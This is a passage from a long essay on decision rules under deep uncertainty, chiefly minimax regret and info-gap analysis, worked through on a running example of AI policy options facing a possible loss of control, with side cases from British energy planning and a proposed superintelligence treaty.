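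Maximin can fail to guide the use of trial data. If both treatments might fail in every patient, every rule for choosing a treatment from the data has the same worst case, so maximin cannot rank the rules. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) notes this known weakness and shows that minimax regret has it too under some sampling designs, when the aim is a good result at a chosen percentile of outcomes instead of a good average. Decision-makers who care most about the worst few per cent of cases therefore cannot assume that minimax regret will always give them an answer.

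Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, and historical data have not shown which model is best. Averaging the models hides their disagreement, so the three researchers treat each credible model as a possible scenario and look for a policy that is close to the best one under every model.

Manski calls minimax regret a reasonable rule but does not claim it is optimal. He thinks nobody can claim more than that when no option dominates. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same position and adds that cases with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

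In a small numerical test, Anderson and Zachary draw the costs of three options in two equally likely scenarios at random between 0 and 1, then compare decision rules by average cost. Choosing the option with the lowest worst cost, which is maximin applied to costs, gives an average of 0.3429. Minimax regret gives 0.3286 in simulation. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and picked the option with the lowest average cost would get 0.325, so minimax regret closes about four fifths of the gap between maximin and that planner. This favours minimax regret for ordinary planning, but it is weak evidence about catastrophes because the test contains no rare, enormous loss.

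### An option that nobody chooses

Savage's rule has a well-known weakness: adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose an official proposes a fourth policy, a crash programme to build superintelligence before any rival. Its payoffs are 90 in Safe, 350 in Rivalry, 0 in Plateau and −2,000 in Loss of control. The regrets at L = 1,000 become:

| Option | Safe | Rivalry | Plateau | Loss of control | Largest regret |
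|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 290 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Licence | 20 | 300 | 5 | 250 | 300 |
| Moratorium | 90 | 390 | 15 | 0 | 390 |
| Crash programme | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1,950 | 1,950 |

Adding the crash programme changes the minimax-regret choice from Moratorium to Licence, even though the rule does not select the programme itself. The programme raises the best available payoff in Rivalry from 60 to 350, which adds 290 to the regret of every other option there. Moratorium already had the largest regret in that column, and it still does. Any proposal with a Rivalry payoff above 210 would have the same effect, as long as its other payoffs were low enough that the rule did not select it.

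Advocates of Accelerate could use the same trick. If they proposed a policy with a payoff of 1,050 in Safe and −2,000 in Loss of control, the largest regrets would be 950 for Accelerate, 970 for Licence and 1,040 for Moratorium. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best one in some scenario, adding a new option with suitable payoffs can always make the existing option the minimax regret choice.

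They are most concerned about governments choosing between projects that private firms propose. In one of their examples, a planner may approve any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. When firms propose all three, the planner approves only Y. If Z is withdrawn, the planner approves X and Y. A competitor of the firm behind X could therefore block X by submitting Z, even though the planner would never approve Z.

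Comparing options two at a time does not avoid the problem, because the comparisons can form a cycle. The table of options F, G and H that produced a majority cycle also produces one here if the best, middle and worst results are worth 3, 2 and 1. F's largest regret against G is 2 and G's against F is 1, so G is preferred to F. Likewise, H is preferred to G and F to H. This cycle is the reverse of the majority cycle because minimax regret depends only on the largest shortfall, not on how many scenarios favour each option.

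One possible fix is to measure regret from the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary suggest this for planners worried about manipulation, because one extreme payoff moves a median much less than a maximum. In the running example, Licence is the median option in every scenario, so its regret is always 0 and it wins. Neither the crash programme nor the size of L changes that, so Licence wins even when L is a trillion. Using the median protects against manipulation, but it also makes the rule ignore the size of the catastrophe.

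Another repair is to set the benchmark in advance. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) does this in a proof by adding one artificial option for each scenario, with a payoff of 0 in that scenario and a very low payoff in all others. The best available payoff is then 0 in every scenario, so an ordinary option's regret is its payoff with the sign reversed, and minimax regret and maximin give the same choice. A planner who wants the two rules to be able to give different choices needs a benchmark that varies between scenarios, and someone has to choose it.

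### What the axioms allow

Milnor showed that, in exchange for this weakness, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of eight axioms. Four are basic requirements that the rule rank all the options consistently, ignore the names of options and scenarios, rank an option higher if it does better in every scenario, and not change its ranking abruptly when payoffs change slightly. Three more require that duplicating a column leave the ranking unchanged, that adding a constant to every payoff in one column also leave it unchanged, and that a random mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either.

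The last axiom says that adding an option must not change the ranking of the others if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Maximin and the rule that gives every scenario equal probability satisfy a stronger version without this condition, but each fails a different axiom.

| Rule | Ranking survives any added option | Ranking survives a constant added to one column | Ranking survives a duplicated column |
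|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |

No rule that meets Milnor's basic axioms can have "yes" in all three columns, so the choice between these rules depends on which failure does the least harm. Minimax regret is a poor choice if the main danger is that interested parties write the list of options. Maximin is worse if payoff levels are hard to compare across scenarios but payoff differences are clear. Puppe and Schlag showed that the axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap across scenarios.

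The economist Jörg Stoye (2011) also derived minimax regret from eight axioms. Because the comparison between two options can depend on what else is available, his axioms describe choices from a given list instead of one fixed ranking. According to Anderson and Zachary, two of them limit the effect of new options. When each option's result is the same in every scenario, the first allows a new option to matter only if the decision-maker chooses it. The second has the same proviso as Milnor's last axiom.

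Because of this proviso, the three inferior versions of Licence, which changed the Borda winner, would have no effect under minimax regret. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, the proviso also rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look more attractive. The crash programme can change the choice because it beats every other option in Rivalry.

*Maximin Safety* proposes a mirror image of minimax regret that favours options whose payoffs stay well above the worst available in each scenario. Under this rule, adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones only if it lowers the worst payoff in some scenario. In the running example at L = 1,000, Licence wins because it is at least 10 above the worst payoff in every scenario, while each of the other options is the worst in at least one. Adding the crash programme makes Accelerate win instead,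 because the crash programme is then the worst option in both Plateau and Loss of control.

Critics reject minimax regret altogether because its choice depends on which options are listed. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) restates it through an axiom of Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, under which a winning option must still win when other options are removed. Licence violates this axiom because it wins with the crash programme on the list and loses without it. Savage himself lost faith in the approach, and by 1972, in the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical school he had left.

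The alternative axioms also have a drawback. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity conditions, their four axioms together imply that an option should be judged only by its best and worst results. An option that does well in 99 scenarios and badly in one would then rank equally with an option that does badly in 99 and well in one, if the two have the same best and worst results. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for regret. If a rule smoothly combines an option's regrets, and adding a third option never changes how it ranks two others, then the rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. This is because a third option can raise every existing option's regret in a scenario by the same amount, and only a weighted sum is sure to preserve their ranking when that happens.

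In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski answers Chernoff by asking what harm the violation does. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that obeying such axioms is no virtue in itself, and observes that the violation never leads anyone to choose a dominated option. This is a good answer when the listed opportunities are real, because if a crash programme could deliver 350 in Rivalry, Moratorium does give up more than it seemed to. The answer is weaker when a lobbyist invented the payoffs, because the government would then change its policy because of an opportunity that never existed.

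### Least worst regret in energy planning

Planners often call the rule least worst regret and have used it for flood defences, waste management and siting facilities. Anderson and Zachary give two reasons for its appeal. Public bodies can apply a clear procedure without defending a probability for each future, which helps them avoid suspicions of favouritism. They can also leave out costs that the decision does not affect. For example, a plan for power stations need not include the cost of building a hydrogen network for home heating, even though that cost differs greatly between futures.

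Britain uses the rule to decide how much generating capacity to buy for a coming winter. In its 2015 report, the system operator, National Grid, assumed a cost of £49,000 for each megawatt of new capacity and £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. At those prices, an extra megawatt is worth buying only if customers would need it for at least about three hours over the winter. Regret comes from buying too much in mild scenarios and too little in severe ones.

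The report covered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary found that two of them determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Both were minor variations at the extremes, and neither was among the five main scenarios. Changing the other 17 would not have affected the recommendation unless one of them became more extreme than these two.

They prove that this is a general feature of such problems. When a planner sets n continuous quantities and costs have a suitable shape, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer under either maximin or minimax regret. The limit does not apply to yes-or-no choices, and one of their examples has three projects and five scenarios that all matter. The running example is a yes-or-no choice, but it too depends heavily on one scenario. At L = 1,000, the government would still choose Moratorium if it deleted any one of the first three columns, but it would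 choose Accelerate if it deleted Loss of control.

Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a few scenarios just as arbitrarily. Recent British practice supports them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) is an independent review of work by NESO, the National Energy System Operator. NESO still uses least worst regret, but now relies more on simulations with random variation and includes fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. To keep reliability at its earlier level, it added 0.4 gigawatts to the result for winter 2027/28 and recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts.

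The panel accepted the adjustment but called it ad hoc, and it wants a formal method for such premiums as the calculation becomes fully probabilistic. It also noted that the two prices used to calculate the regrets are more than ten years old. Those prices set the balance between buying too much and buying too little, much as L and the Rivalry payoffs do for the AI policies.

### The two errors over a treaty

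The treaty against artificial superintelligence proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) suits a regret analysis because *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes the consequences of each mistake. Wrongly continuing AI development would lead to extinction. A country that wrongly halts it risks falling behind others, and the halt could also delay a cure for cancer or fusion power by many years.

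Let E be the loss from extinction and B the total cost of halting without need. If we ignore any benefits that come before a catastrophe, the regrets are:

| Choice | Treaty would prevent extinction | Extinction happens either way | No extinction either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and halt | 0 | 0 | B |
| Continue | E | 0 | 0 |

A government using minimax regret signs if E is larger than B. It only has to judge which loss is larger, without estimating any probabilities or the exact size of either loss. Few people would say that a delayed cure for cancer is worse than extinction, so signing seems the obvious choice.

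The middle column shows where the argument needs most support. Continuing causes regret only if the treaty would have worked. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* breaks the book's case for catastrophe into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that its goals would not be compatible with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. The case for signing also requires that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for these two claims much less fully.

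Minimax regret involves very little scrutiny of these two claims. Under this rule, a government must sign if it lists even one scenario in which the treaty works, however doubtful that scenario is. But the recommendation weakens if the list includes a scenario in which halting itself causes a catastrophe. The paper notes that the book's framing leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as malicious use of less advanced AI. If a treaty made one of those much worse, signing could also have a regret close to E, and the rule would no longer clearly favour either choice.

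The paper also notes that both decisions are reversible in principle, since a country can leave the treaty or join it later. But according to the book's fourth claim, a country can join later only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The regret table omits this difference in timing and any warning that might arrive before the decision becomes final.

### Does the rule follow the worst case fanatically?

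Critics say that minimax regret, like maximin, lets one extreme and improbable scenario determine the choice, and that it can mean giving up enormous gains or ignoring much likelier harms. The objection about gains is mostly unfair. Minimax regret counts a missed gain as regret, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a catastrophe. At L = 1,000, the government would choose Licence if Accelerate's payoff in Safe were 1,000 instead of 100, and would choose Accelerate if that payoff were above 1,030. Under maximin, no improvement in Safe could change the choice.

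The objection about probability is correct. Like maximin, minimax regret gives the same answer however unlikely Loss of control is. Excluding very unlikely scenarios would avoid this, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and a scenario just above it would still count in full.

Manski and the economist Jeff Dominitz propose a gradual version in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. Each scenario gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs on the list, and the decision-maker multiplies the regrets in that scenario by its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, so changing one does not require changing the others.

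Suppose Loss of control has weight m and the other scenarios have weight 1. At L = 1,000, the largest weighted regrets are 950m for Accelerate, the larger of 20 and 250m for Licence, and 100 for Moratorium. The government chooses Moratorium if m is above 0.4, Licence if m is between about 0.02 and 0.4, and Accelerate if m is lower.

Dominitz and Manski show that this rule always respects dominance, ignores scenarios with zero weight, and never counts extra weight on a scenario against the option that is best in it. Weighted maximin often lacks one of the last two properties. For example, if Loss of control has weight 0, every weighted payoff in its column is 0, so Accelerate and Licence tie with a worst payoff of 0, although Accelerate is better in every scenario with positive weight.

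An extreme L still influences the choice after weighting, because the government chooses Moratorium whenever m multiplied by L is above 400. If L is a billion, it chooses Moratorium unless m is below 0.0000004, and nobody can judge such a small weight reliably. The weighted rule is less fanatical about improbable scenarios, but only if the decision-maker supplies weights that are very like probabilities.

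A limit on a scenario's probability may be easier to defend than an exact weight. Anderson and Zachary suggest keeping a set of allowed probabilities, for example by requiring an extreme scenario to be less likely than the main scenario it comes from. The decision-maker then finds each option's highest expected regret within the set. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a related rule that also gives less weight to less credible probabilities.

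Suppose the experts agree only that the probability of Loss of control is at most 10%. At L = 1,000, the highest expected regret is 95 for Accelerate (950 × 0.1), 43 for Licence (20 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.1) and 100 for Moratorium (when Rivalry is certain). The government now chooses Licence. It would choose Accelerate if the experts agreed on a limit below about 3%, and Moratorium if they could not agree on one below about 35%.

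## Info-gap analysis

If experts agree on a limit for the probability of Loss of control, a government can compare the worst results of its options within that limit. But often it has only a best estimate and no idea how wrong that estimate might be. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for such cases and published his main book on it in 2001.

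An info-gap is the gap between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. In a 2019 post on the blog Integration and Implementation Insights, Ben-Haim recommends first identifying the essential outcomes, then ranking the options by how robustly they achieve them.

### From an estimate to a robustness figure

The analysis has four steps:

1. Take a best estimate of the uncertain quantity. In the running example this quantity is p, the probability of Loss of control, and the estimate is 1%.
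2. Build nested sets of possible error around the estimate. The set U(h) contains every probability within h percentage points of 1%.
3. Set the critical level, c, which is the lowest result the government will accept.
4. For each option, find the largest h at which the option still meets the critical level for every probability in U(h). This h is the option's robustness.

If V(a, p) is the expected value of option a when the probability is p, the formula is:

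robustness of a = max { h ≥ 0 : V(a, p) ≥ c for every p in U(h) }

The analyst prefers the option with the largest robustness. In slides from Technion (2017), Ben-Haim states two axioms for the uncertainty sets U(h). Contraction means that U(0) contains only the estimate, and nesting means that each set contains every set with a smaller h. The analyst doesn't need to name a largest h, so the method doesn't require a known worst case.

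Ben-Haim calls this strategy robust satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, argues that choosing the option with the best predicted outcome ignores the chance that the prediction is badly wrong. Probabilistic predictions have the same problem, because the probabilities of rare events are often the least reliable part of a model.

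### The three policies when the probability is uncertain

Suppose that Safe, Rivalry and Plateau are equally likely if control doesn't fail, and that L is 1,000. Accelerate then has an average payoff of 60 in those three scenarios and a payoff of −1,000 in Loss of control. The expected values are:

- Accelerate: 60 − 1,060p
- Licence: 48.3 − 348.3p
- Moratorium: −8.3 − 41.7p

At the estimate of p = 1%, the expected values are 49.4 for Accelerate, 44.9 for Licence and −8.8 for Moratorium. If the critical level is 0, Accelerate meets it until p reaches 5.7% and Licence until p reaches 13.9%, so their robustness is 4.7 and 12.9 percentage points. Moratorium fails even if the estimate is right, because its expected value is negative. The government chooses Licence, giving up about 4.5 in expected value to tolerate a much larger error in the estimate.

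The choice changes with the critical level. The table gives the highest p at which each option still meets it.

| Critical level | Accelerate | Licence | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.4% | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate |
| 40 | 1.9% | 2.4% | fails at the estimate |
| 0 | 5.7% | 13.9% | fails at the estimate |
| −20 | 7.5% | 19.6% | 28.0% |
| −50 | 10.4% | 28.2% | 100% |

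Accelerate is the most robust option for critical levels above 42.6, Licence for levels between −16 and 42.6, and Moratorium for levels below −16. A government with modest requirements therefore chooses a more cautious policy, because it can give up gains in exchange for protection. An option has no robustness when the critical level equals its predicted result. For Accelerate that level is 49.4, where any underestimate of p makes it fall short.

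Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better but is less well understood, and the other is familiar and more modest. He concludes that no general rule, such as always trying to improve, can settle it, because the choice depends on what the decision-maker needs.

### Choosing the critical level

Sometimes a critical level already exists, as when a regulator requires a failure probability below one in a million per year. In other cases, people say they want the maximum but need less. Ben-Haim gives the example of a stockbroker who advertises the highest possible returns but boasts at the end of the year of having beaten other brokers.

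The choice of level also matters in conservation, where the extinction of a species is an unrecoverable loss. A 2008 info-gap study of the Sumatran tiger by Eve McDonald-Madden, Peter Baxter and Hugh Possingham found that the most robust way to spend money against poaching depended on the level of performance managers would accept, the budget, and the period over which they considered extinction. Sometimes the robust strategy meant giving up on some groups of tigers to save others.

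A critical level for expected value is a weak safeguard against an unrecoverable loss, because gains in the other scenarios can offset that loss in the average. At p = 13.9%, Licence still meets a critical level of 0, although the overall chance of total loss is about 4.2%.

The government could instead set a limit on the chance of total loss, which is p under Accelerate, 0.3p under Licence and 0.05p under Moratorium. With a limit of 1%, Accelerate has no margin for error, Licence stays within the limit until p exceeds 3.3%, and Moratorium does so until p exceeds 20%. Moratorium is the most robust option for any limit between 0.05% and 30%, whatever the values of L and the other payoffs. A limit of one in a million would rule out all three options at the estimated p, since even Moratorium has a 500-in-a-million chance of total loss.

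Info-gap analysis also measures opportuneness, the smallest error in the estimate that would make some ambitious result possible. Accelerate could reach an expected value of 55 if p were 0.47% instead of 1%, but Licence could never reach 55. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options of similar robustness, or accepting slightly less robustness for a much better chance of a windfall.

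### When the size of the loss is uncertain

The same steps work for L. Suppose p is known to be 1%, the best estimate of L is 1,000 and the critical level is 0. Accelerate then meets the critical level for L up to 5,940 and Licence for L up to 15,950, while Moratorium still falls short of it at the best estimate. Licence is again the most robust.

These figures don't show how the options compare at much larger losses. If L is really a million, the expected values are about −9,941 for Accelerate, −2,952 for Licence and −508 for Moratorium. Moratorium is by far the best, and it beats Licence once L exceeds 22,440. But it ranks last on robustness, because robustness depends only on where each option first misses the critical level.

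The government would have to lower its critical level to about −508 to make any option robust to a loss of a million, and only Moratorium would then qualify. L therefore affects the result only until an option fails, after which a loss of 16,000 and a loss of a trillion count the same.

Errors in p and L also compound, because the expected loss depends on their product. If both are underestimated by the same factor, Accelerate fails when that factor reaches 2.4 and Licence when it reaches 3.9. Testing one quantity at a time gives much larger margins, of 5.7 for Accelerate and 13.9 for Licence when p varies, and about 5.9 and 16 when L varies.

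### The objection that the analysis is local

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory since 2006. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) argues that a method for severe uncertainty cannot rely on the neighbourhood of one estimate, because that estimate may be a wild guess. The theory also uses no likelihoods, so it does not imply that the true value is closer to the estimate than to any other value.

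The analyst widens the set around the estimate only until an option first fails. Sniedovich calls the unexamined rest of the range the "No-man's Land". He equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, which engineers and mathematicians have used since the 1960s to measure how far they can disturb a system before it becomes unstable. He considers it suitable for small disturbances around a reliable value, but unsuitable when the estimate is a wild guess.

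Ranking options by robustness can mislead. Suppose option K misses the critical level only when p is between 3% and 4%, and option M misses it whenever p is above 5%. With an estimate of 1%, K's robustness is 2 percentage points and M's is 4, so the analyst prefers M. But K meets the critical level at 99% of the possible values of p, and M at only 5%.

This cannot happen with the three policies when p is the only uncertain quantity. Each policy's expected value falls steadily as p rises, so a policy that fails at one value of p also fails at every higher value. The same is true of L. For these policies, the robustness figure is therefore the exact boundary between success and failure over the whole range. But L has no upper limit, so even a policy with a boundary of 15,950 fails over nearly all of L's range.

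Ben-Haim replied to Sniedovich that starting from the analyst's models does not make a theory local, since every robustness method does that. He argued that the analyst has to judge whether an option's robustness is large enough to justify confidence in it over a wide range or only near the estimate.

The reply works for the three policies but not for K and M, where the size of the robustness figure is misleading. It also requires the analyst to make a judgement that the theory cannot supply. Licence tolerates an L of about 16 times the estimate, and whether that is large depends on how wrong the estimate could be. The earlier figure of 100 million for a very cautious government is 100,000 times the estimate, so even on Ben-Haim's view the analysis gives little reason for confidence in Licence.

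### Whether info-gap is a form of maximin

Sniedovich's other main objection is that info-gap robustness is maximin under a new name. His proof treats the choice as a game. The decision-maker picks an option and a value of h, trying to make h as large as possible. An opponent then looks for a value in U(h) at which the option misses the critical level, and if one exists, that h is not allowed. The largest allowed h is the info-gap robustness. The worst case therefore appears in the requirement the option must meet rather than in the quantity the decision-maker maximizes.

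According to Ben-Haim, an analyst using maximin asks how bad the worst case is, which requires some idea of what the worst case is. An analyst using info-gap instead asks how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable. He says the two methods sometimes, but not always, lead to the same recommendation.

The two claims are compatible because the proof is sound but does not mean that info-gap and an ordinary maximin analysis choose the same option. If the government can name the highest plausible p and applies maximin to the expected values up to that limit, it chooses Accelerate for limits below about 1.6%, Licence for limits between 1.6% and 18.5%, and Moratorium above that. The info-gap choice changes at the same two crossing points, where the critical levels are 42.6 and −16. A government can use maximin if it can name the largest plausible error, or info-gap if it can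 name only the result it needs.

They also disagree about unbounded quantities. Ben-Haim says there is usually no worst case when the sets can grow without limit, because a more extreme event is always worse. Sniedovich replies that an unbounded range can still have a worst case. The sine function, for example, has a minimum over the whole number line. He is right in general, but the expected values of the three policies fall without limit as L grows, so ordinary maximin would have no worst payoffs to compare. Info-gap still ranks Licence above Accelerate.

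### Robustness and the chance of success

A robustness figure measures how large an error a policy can tolerate, not a probability. Sniedovich quotes a 1994 article in which Ben-Haim warned that the size of the tolerated error "has no connotation of likelihood". By 2012, however, Ben-Haim was arguing that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, so robustness can stand in for probability.

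His simplest case is a choice between keeping a familiar technology, whose result is certain, and adopting a new one. Keeping the familiar technology is sure to succeed if its result meets the critical level. Otherwise it is sure to fail, so switching cannot be worse. The decision-maker can therefore maximize the chance of success without any probabilities for the new technology.

The argument also applies to Licence and Accelerate at a critical level of 0. Licence meets that level at every value of p where Accelerate does, and at others as well, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever probabilities are assigned to the values of p. With K and M, each option succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so the more robust one may be much less likely to succeed.

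Ben-Haim also points to evidence that animals searching for food and investors in financial markets often follow robust strategies, even though competition should weed out those who make bad bets. This evidence is weaker support for using such strategies in choices about catastrophes, because competition can reward a good strategy over many bets, and no more bets can follow an unrecoverable loss.

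Some users of the method have added likelihoods to it. According to Sniedovich, the flood researchers Jim Hall and Hamish Harvey assumed in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This would justify starting from the estimate, but it brings back the kind of information the theory was meant to do without. Sniedovich also quotes a 2009 report for the British environment department that called it paradoxical to assume that the most likely future is known when the uncertainty is severe.

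The ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended the method. They had worked with Ben-Haim on a 2005 study that used it to rank ways of protecting the Sumatran rhino. According to Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), Burgman objected in 2008 that Sniedovich's idea of severe uncertainty was "too narrow to be useful". Sniedovich answered that the idea was Ben-Haim's own, because Ben-Haim allows the estimate to be a wild guess that is probably far from the truth.

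If ecologists usually have a rough but informative estimate, a local analysis can be useful to them, and Sniedovich's objection applies mainly to Ben-Haim's claims for the theory. But estimates of L for an AI catastrophe are closer to the wild guesses Sniedovich has in mind.

Burgman and Regan later argued in a letter to *Ecological Applications* that info-gap theory fills a gap in the field. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, replied that maximin and the radius of stability had filled any such gap decades earlier. This reply concerns who invented the method first and leaves open whether ecologists were using the older tools.

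### What a review of ecological uses found

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviews how ecologists use the method and raises four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, the choice of error sets is arbitrary, and users introduce ideas of plausibility that have no basis in the theory. It advises ecologists not to use info-gap as the default method for severe uncertainty.

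The results in the running example are sensitive to the estimate of p. If the estimate were 7% instead of 1%, then at a critical level of 0, Accelerate would fail even with no error in the estimate, and Licence's margin would shrink from 12.9 points to 6.9. At an estimate of 15%, all three options would fail, and the analyst could not rank them without lowering the critical level.

The choice of error sets matters once two quantities are uncertain. Suppose the critical level is −20 and the government is unsure of both p and the chance of Rivalry. It estimates that Rivalry has a one-in-three chance if control does not fail, with Safe and Plateau sharing the rest equally. If the analyst lets both probabilities err by the same number of percentage points, Moratorium, which does badly in Rivalry, tolerates an error of up to 13.7 points and Accelerate one of up to 6.5.

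The analyst might instead let both err by the same proportion of their estimates. Accelerate then tolerates an error of about 650% and Moratorium one of only 70%, which reverses their order. Licence is the most robust of the three in both cases, but the theory doesn't determine which kind of set is right.

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the method almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. They typically ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about how the parameters depend on each other, which can be just as severe. The calculations above have the same limitation, because they vary p, L and the chance of Rivalry but hold fixed the list of four scenarios and the 30% chance of total loss under Licence.

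### A comparison on an abrupt climate threshold

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap with robust decision making on a problem with a possible abrupt loss. Robert Lempert and others developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation. Its users simulate strategies over many plausible futures, then look for the conditions in which each strategy fails. They do not need to start from a best estimate.

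The problem was how to limit greenhouse gas emissions when the climate may respond abruptly beyond an unknown threshold and policymakers may learn about that threshold over time. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) describes an earlier draft of the study. The draft used a version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, in which the North Atlantic ocean circulation could collapse once carbon dioxide passed an uncertain level. It compared four emission strategies over 2,662 combinations of four uncertain parameters.

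Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. The methods differ in the order of analysis, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities. Their agreement is some evidence that the choice of method mattered less than their shared climate model, but it is not evidence that either method handles thresholds outside the 2,662 combinations.

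Sniedovich thought the info-gap part of the draft was unnecessary. With four strategies and 2,662 combinations, a computer can check every strategy in every combination by calculating only about 10,600 results, so he saw no reason to examine just the neighbourhood of an estimate. This is a strong objection whenever the list of cases is short. He also complained that the draft did not specify the function that turned each strategy and combination into a result, so readers could not check the figures.

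The draft stated that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both summarize trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. Sniedovich saw this as a retreat, since Ben-Haim and others had written that the most robust option is best. But the more modest claim fits the table of critical levels above, where the useful result is the levels at which the preferred policy changes.

### Satisficing over a range of futures

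Robust satisficing can start without an estimate. In robust decision making, for example, the usual recommendation is to choose a strategy that does reasonably well over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this recommendation as a general norm, and their questions are also relevant to info-gap.

One objection to info-gap analysis is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Saying that one option does well over a wider range of futures than another requires measuring the ranges. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the idea to a 1972 article by Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta, who noted that their robustness measure was equivalent to giving every future equal probability and every acceptable result the same value. A recommendation that relies on such a measure assumes the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

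Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible reply to this objection for decision-makers who compare options over a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures. If the evidence is too poor to make any one distribution correct, a measure of how many distributions favour an option is not a probability that one of them is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and they find the objection harder to avoid for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

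They also ask why an option should be good enough over many distributions instead of the best over many. The domain criterion, which goes back to a 1966 article by Martin Starr, selects the option that is best over the most distributions. For the three policies, each value of p gives one distribution over the scenarios. If all values of p from 0 to 100% count equally, Moratorium has the highest expected value over 81.5% of the range, Licence over 16.8% and Accelerate over 1.6%, so the domain criterion selects Moratorium. Satisficing with a critical level of 0 selects Licence, which is acceptable over 13.9% of the range, compared with 5.7% for Accelerate and none for Moratorium.

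Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by an analogy with voting. The domain criterion resembles plurality voting, in which each distribution votes only for its favourite option, while satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each distribution votes for every option it makes acceptable. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly, the tax alone wins under plurality voting with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the split does not hurt the combined policy.

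This protection depends on a fixed threshold, which ensures that a new option does not affect whether the others are acceptable. Researchers who use robust decision making often define a good enough result by its regret. Adding an option can then make an acceptable result unacceptable, just as adding the crash programme changed the minimax-regret choice. The voting analogy also leaves a gap that Mogensen and Thorstad call the strongest obstacle to their case. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting but still worse than methods that need no threshold.

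They have a separate reason for using fixed thresholds where a catastrophe is possible. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have prevented it. A regret threshold would not count such a loss. In the earlier case where policy makes almost no difference once control fails, all three options would be acceptable in that scenario under any regret threshold of 10 or more, but all three would fail a fixed threshold of −100.

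## Expected value and the size of the catastrophic loss

The info-gap analysis compared expected values at many possible values of p, the probability of Loss of control, without treating any of them as correct. A decision-maker who is willing to commit to probabilities can choose by expected value directly. For each option a, they multiply the payoff in every scenario s by the probability of that scenario and add up the results:

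EV(a) = sum over all s of P(s) × u(a(s))

Decision makers who use expected value multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Of the methods so far, only this one uses both the full size of the catastrophic loss, L, and the probability that it will occur.

### Why anyone should maximize an average

Averages are easy to defend when a decision repeats many times, but an unrecoverable loss can happen only once. The main justification is therefore a set of axioms about preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four:

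- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.

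Their proof translates every option into a gamble between the best and worst payoffs, which in the running example are 100 and total loss. By Continuity, every other payoff is as good as some mixture of these two. At L = 1,000, a payoff of 50 is as good as a 95.5% chance of 100 and a 4.5% chance of total loss. By Independence, the government can swap each payoff for its mixture without making an option better or worse. Each option then becomes a single gamble between 100 and total loss, and the government should take the one with the highest chance of 100.

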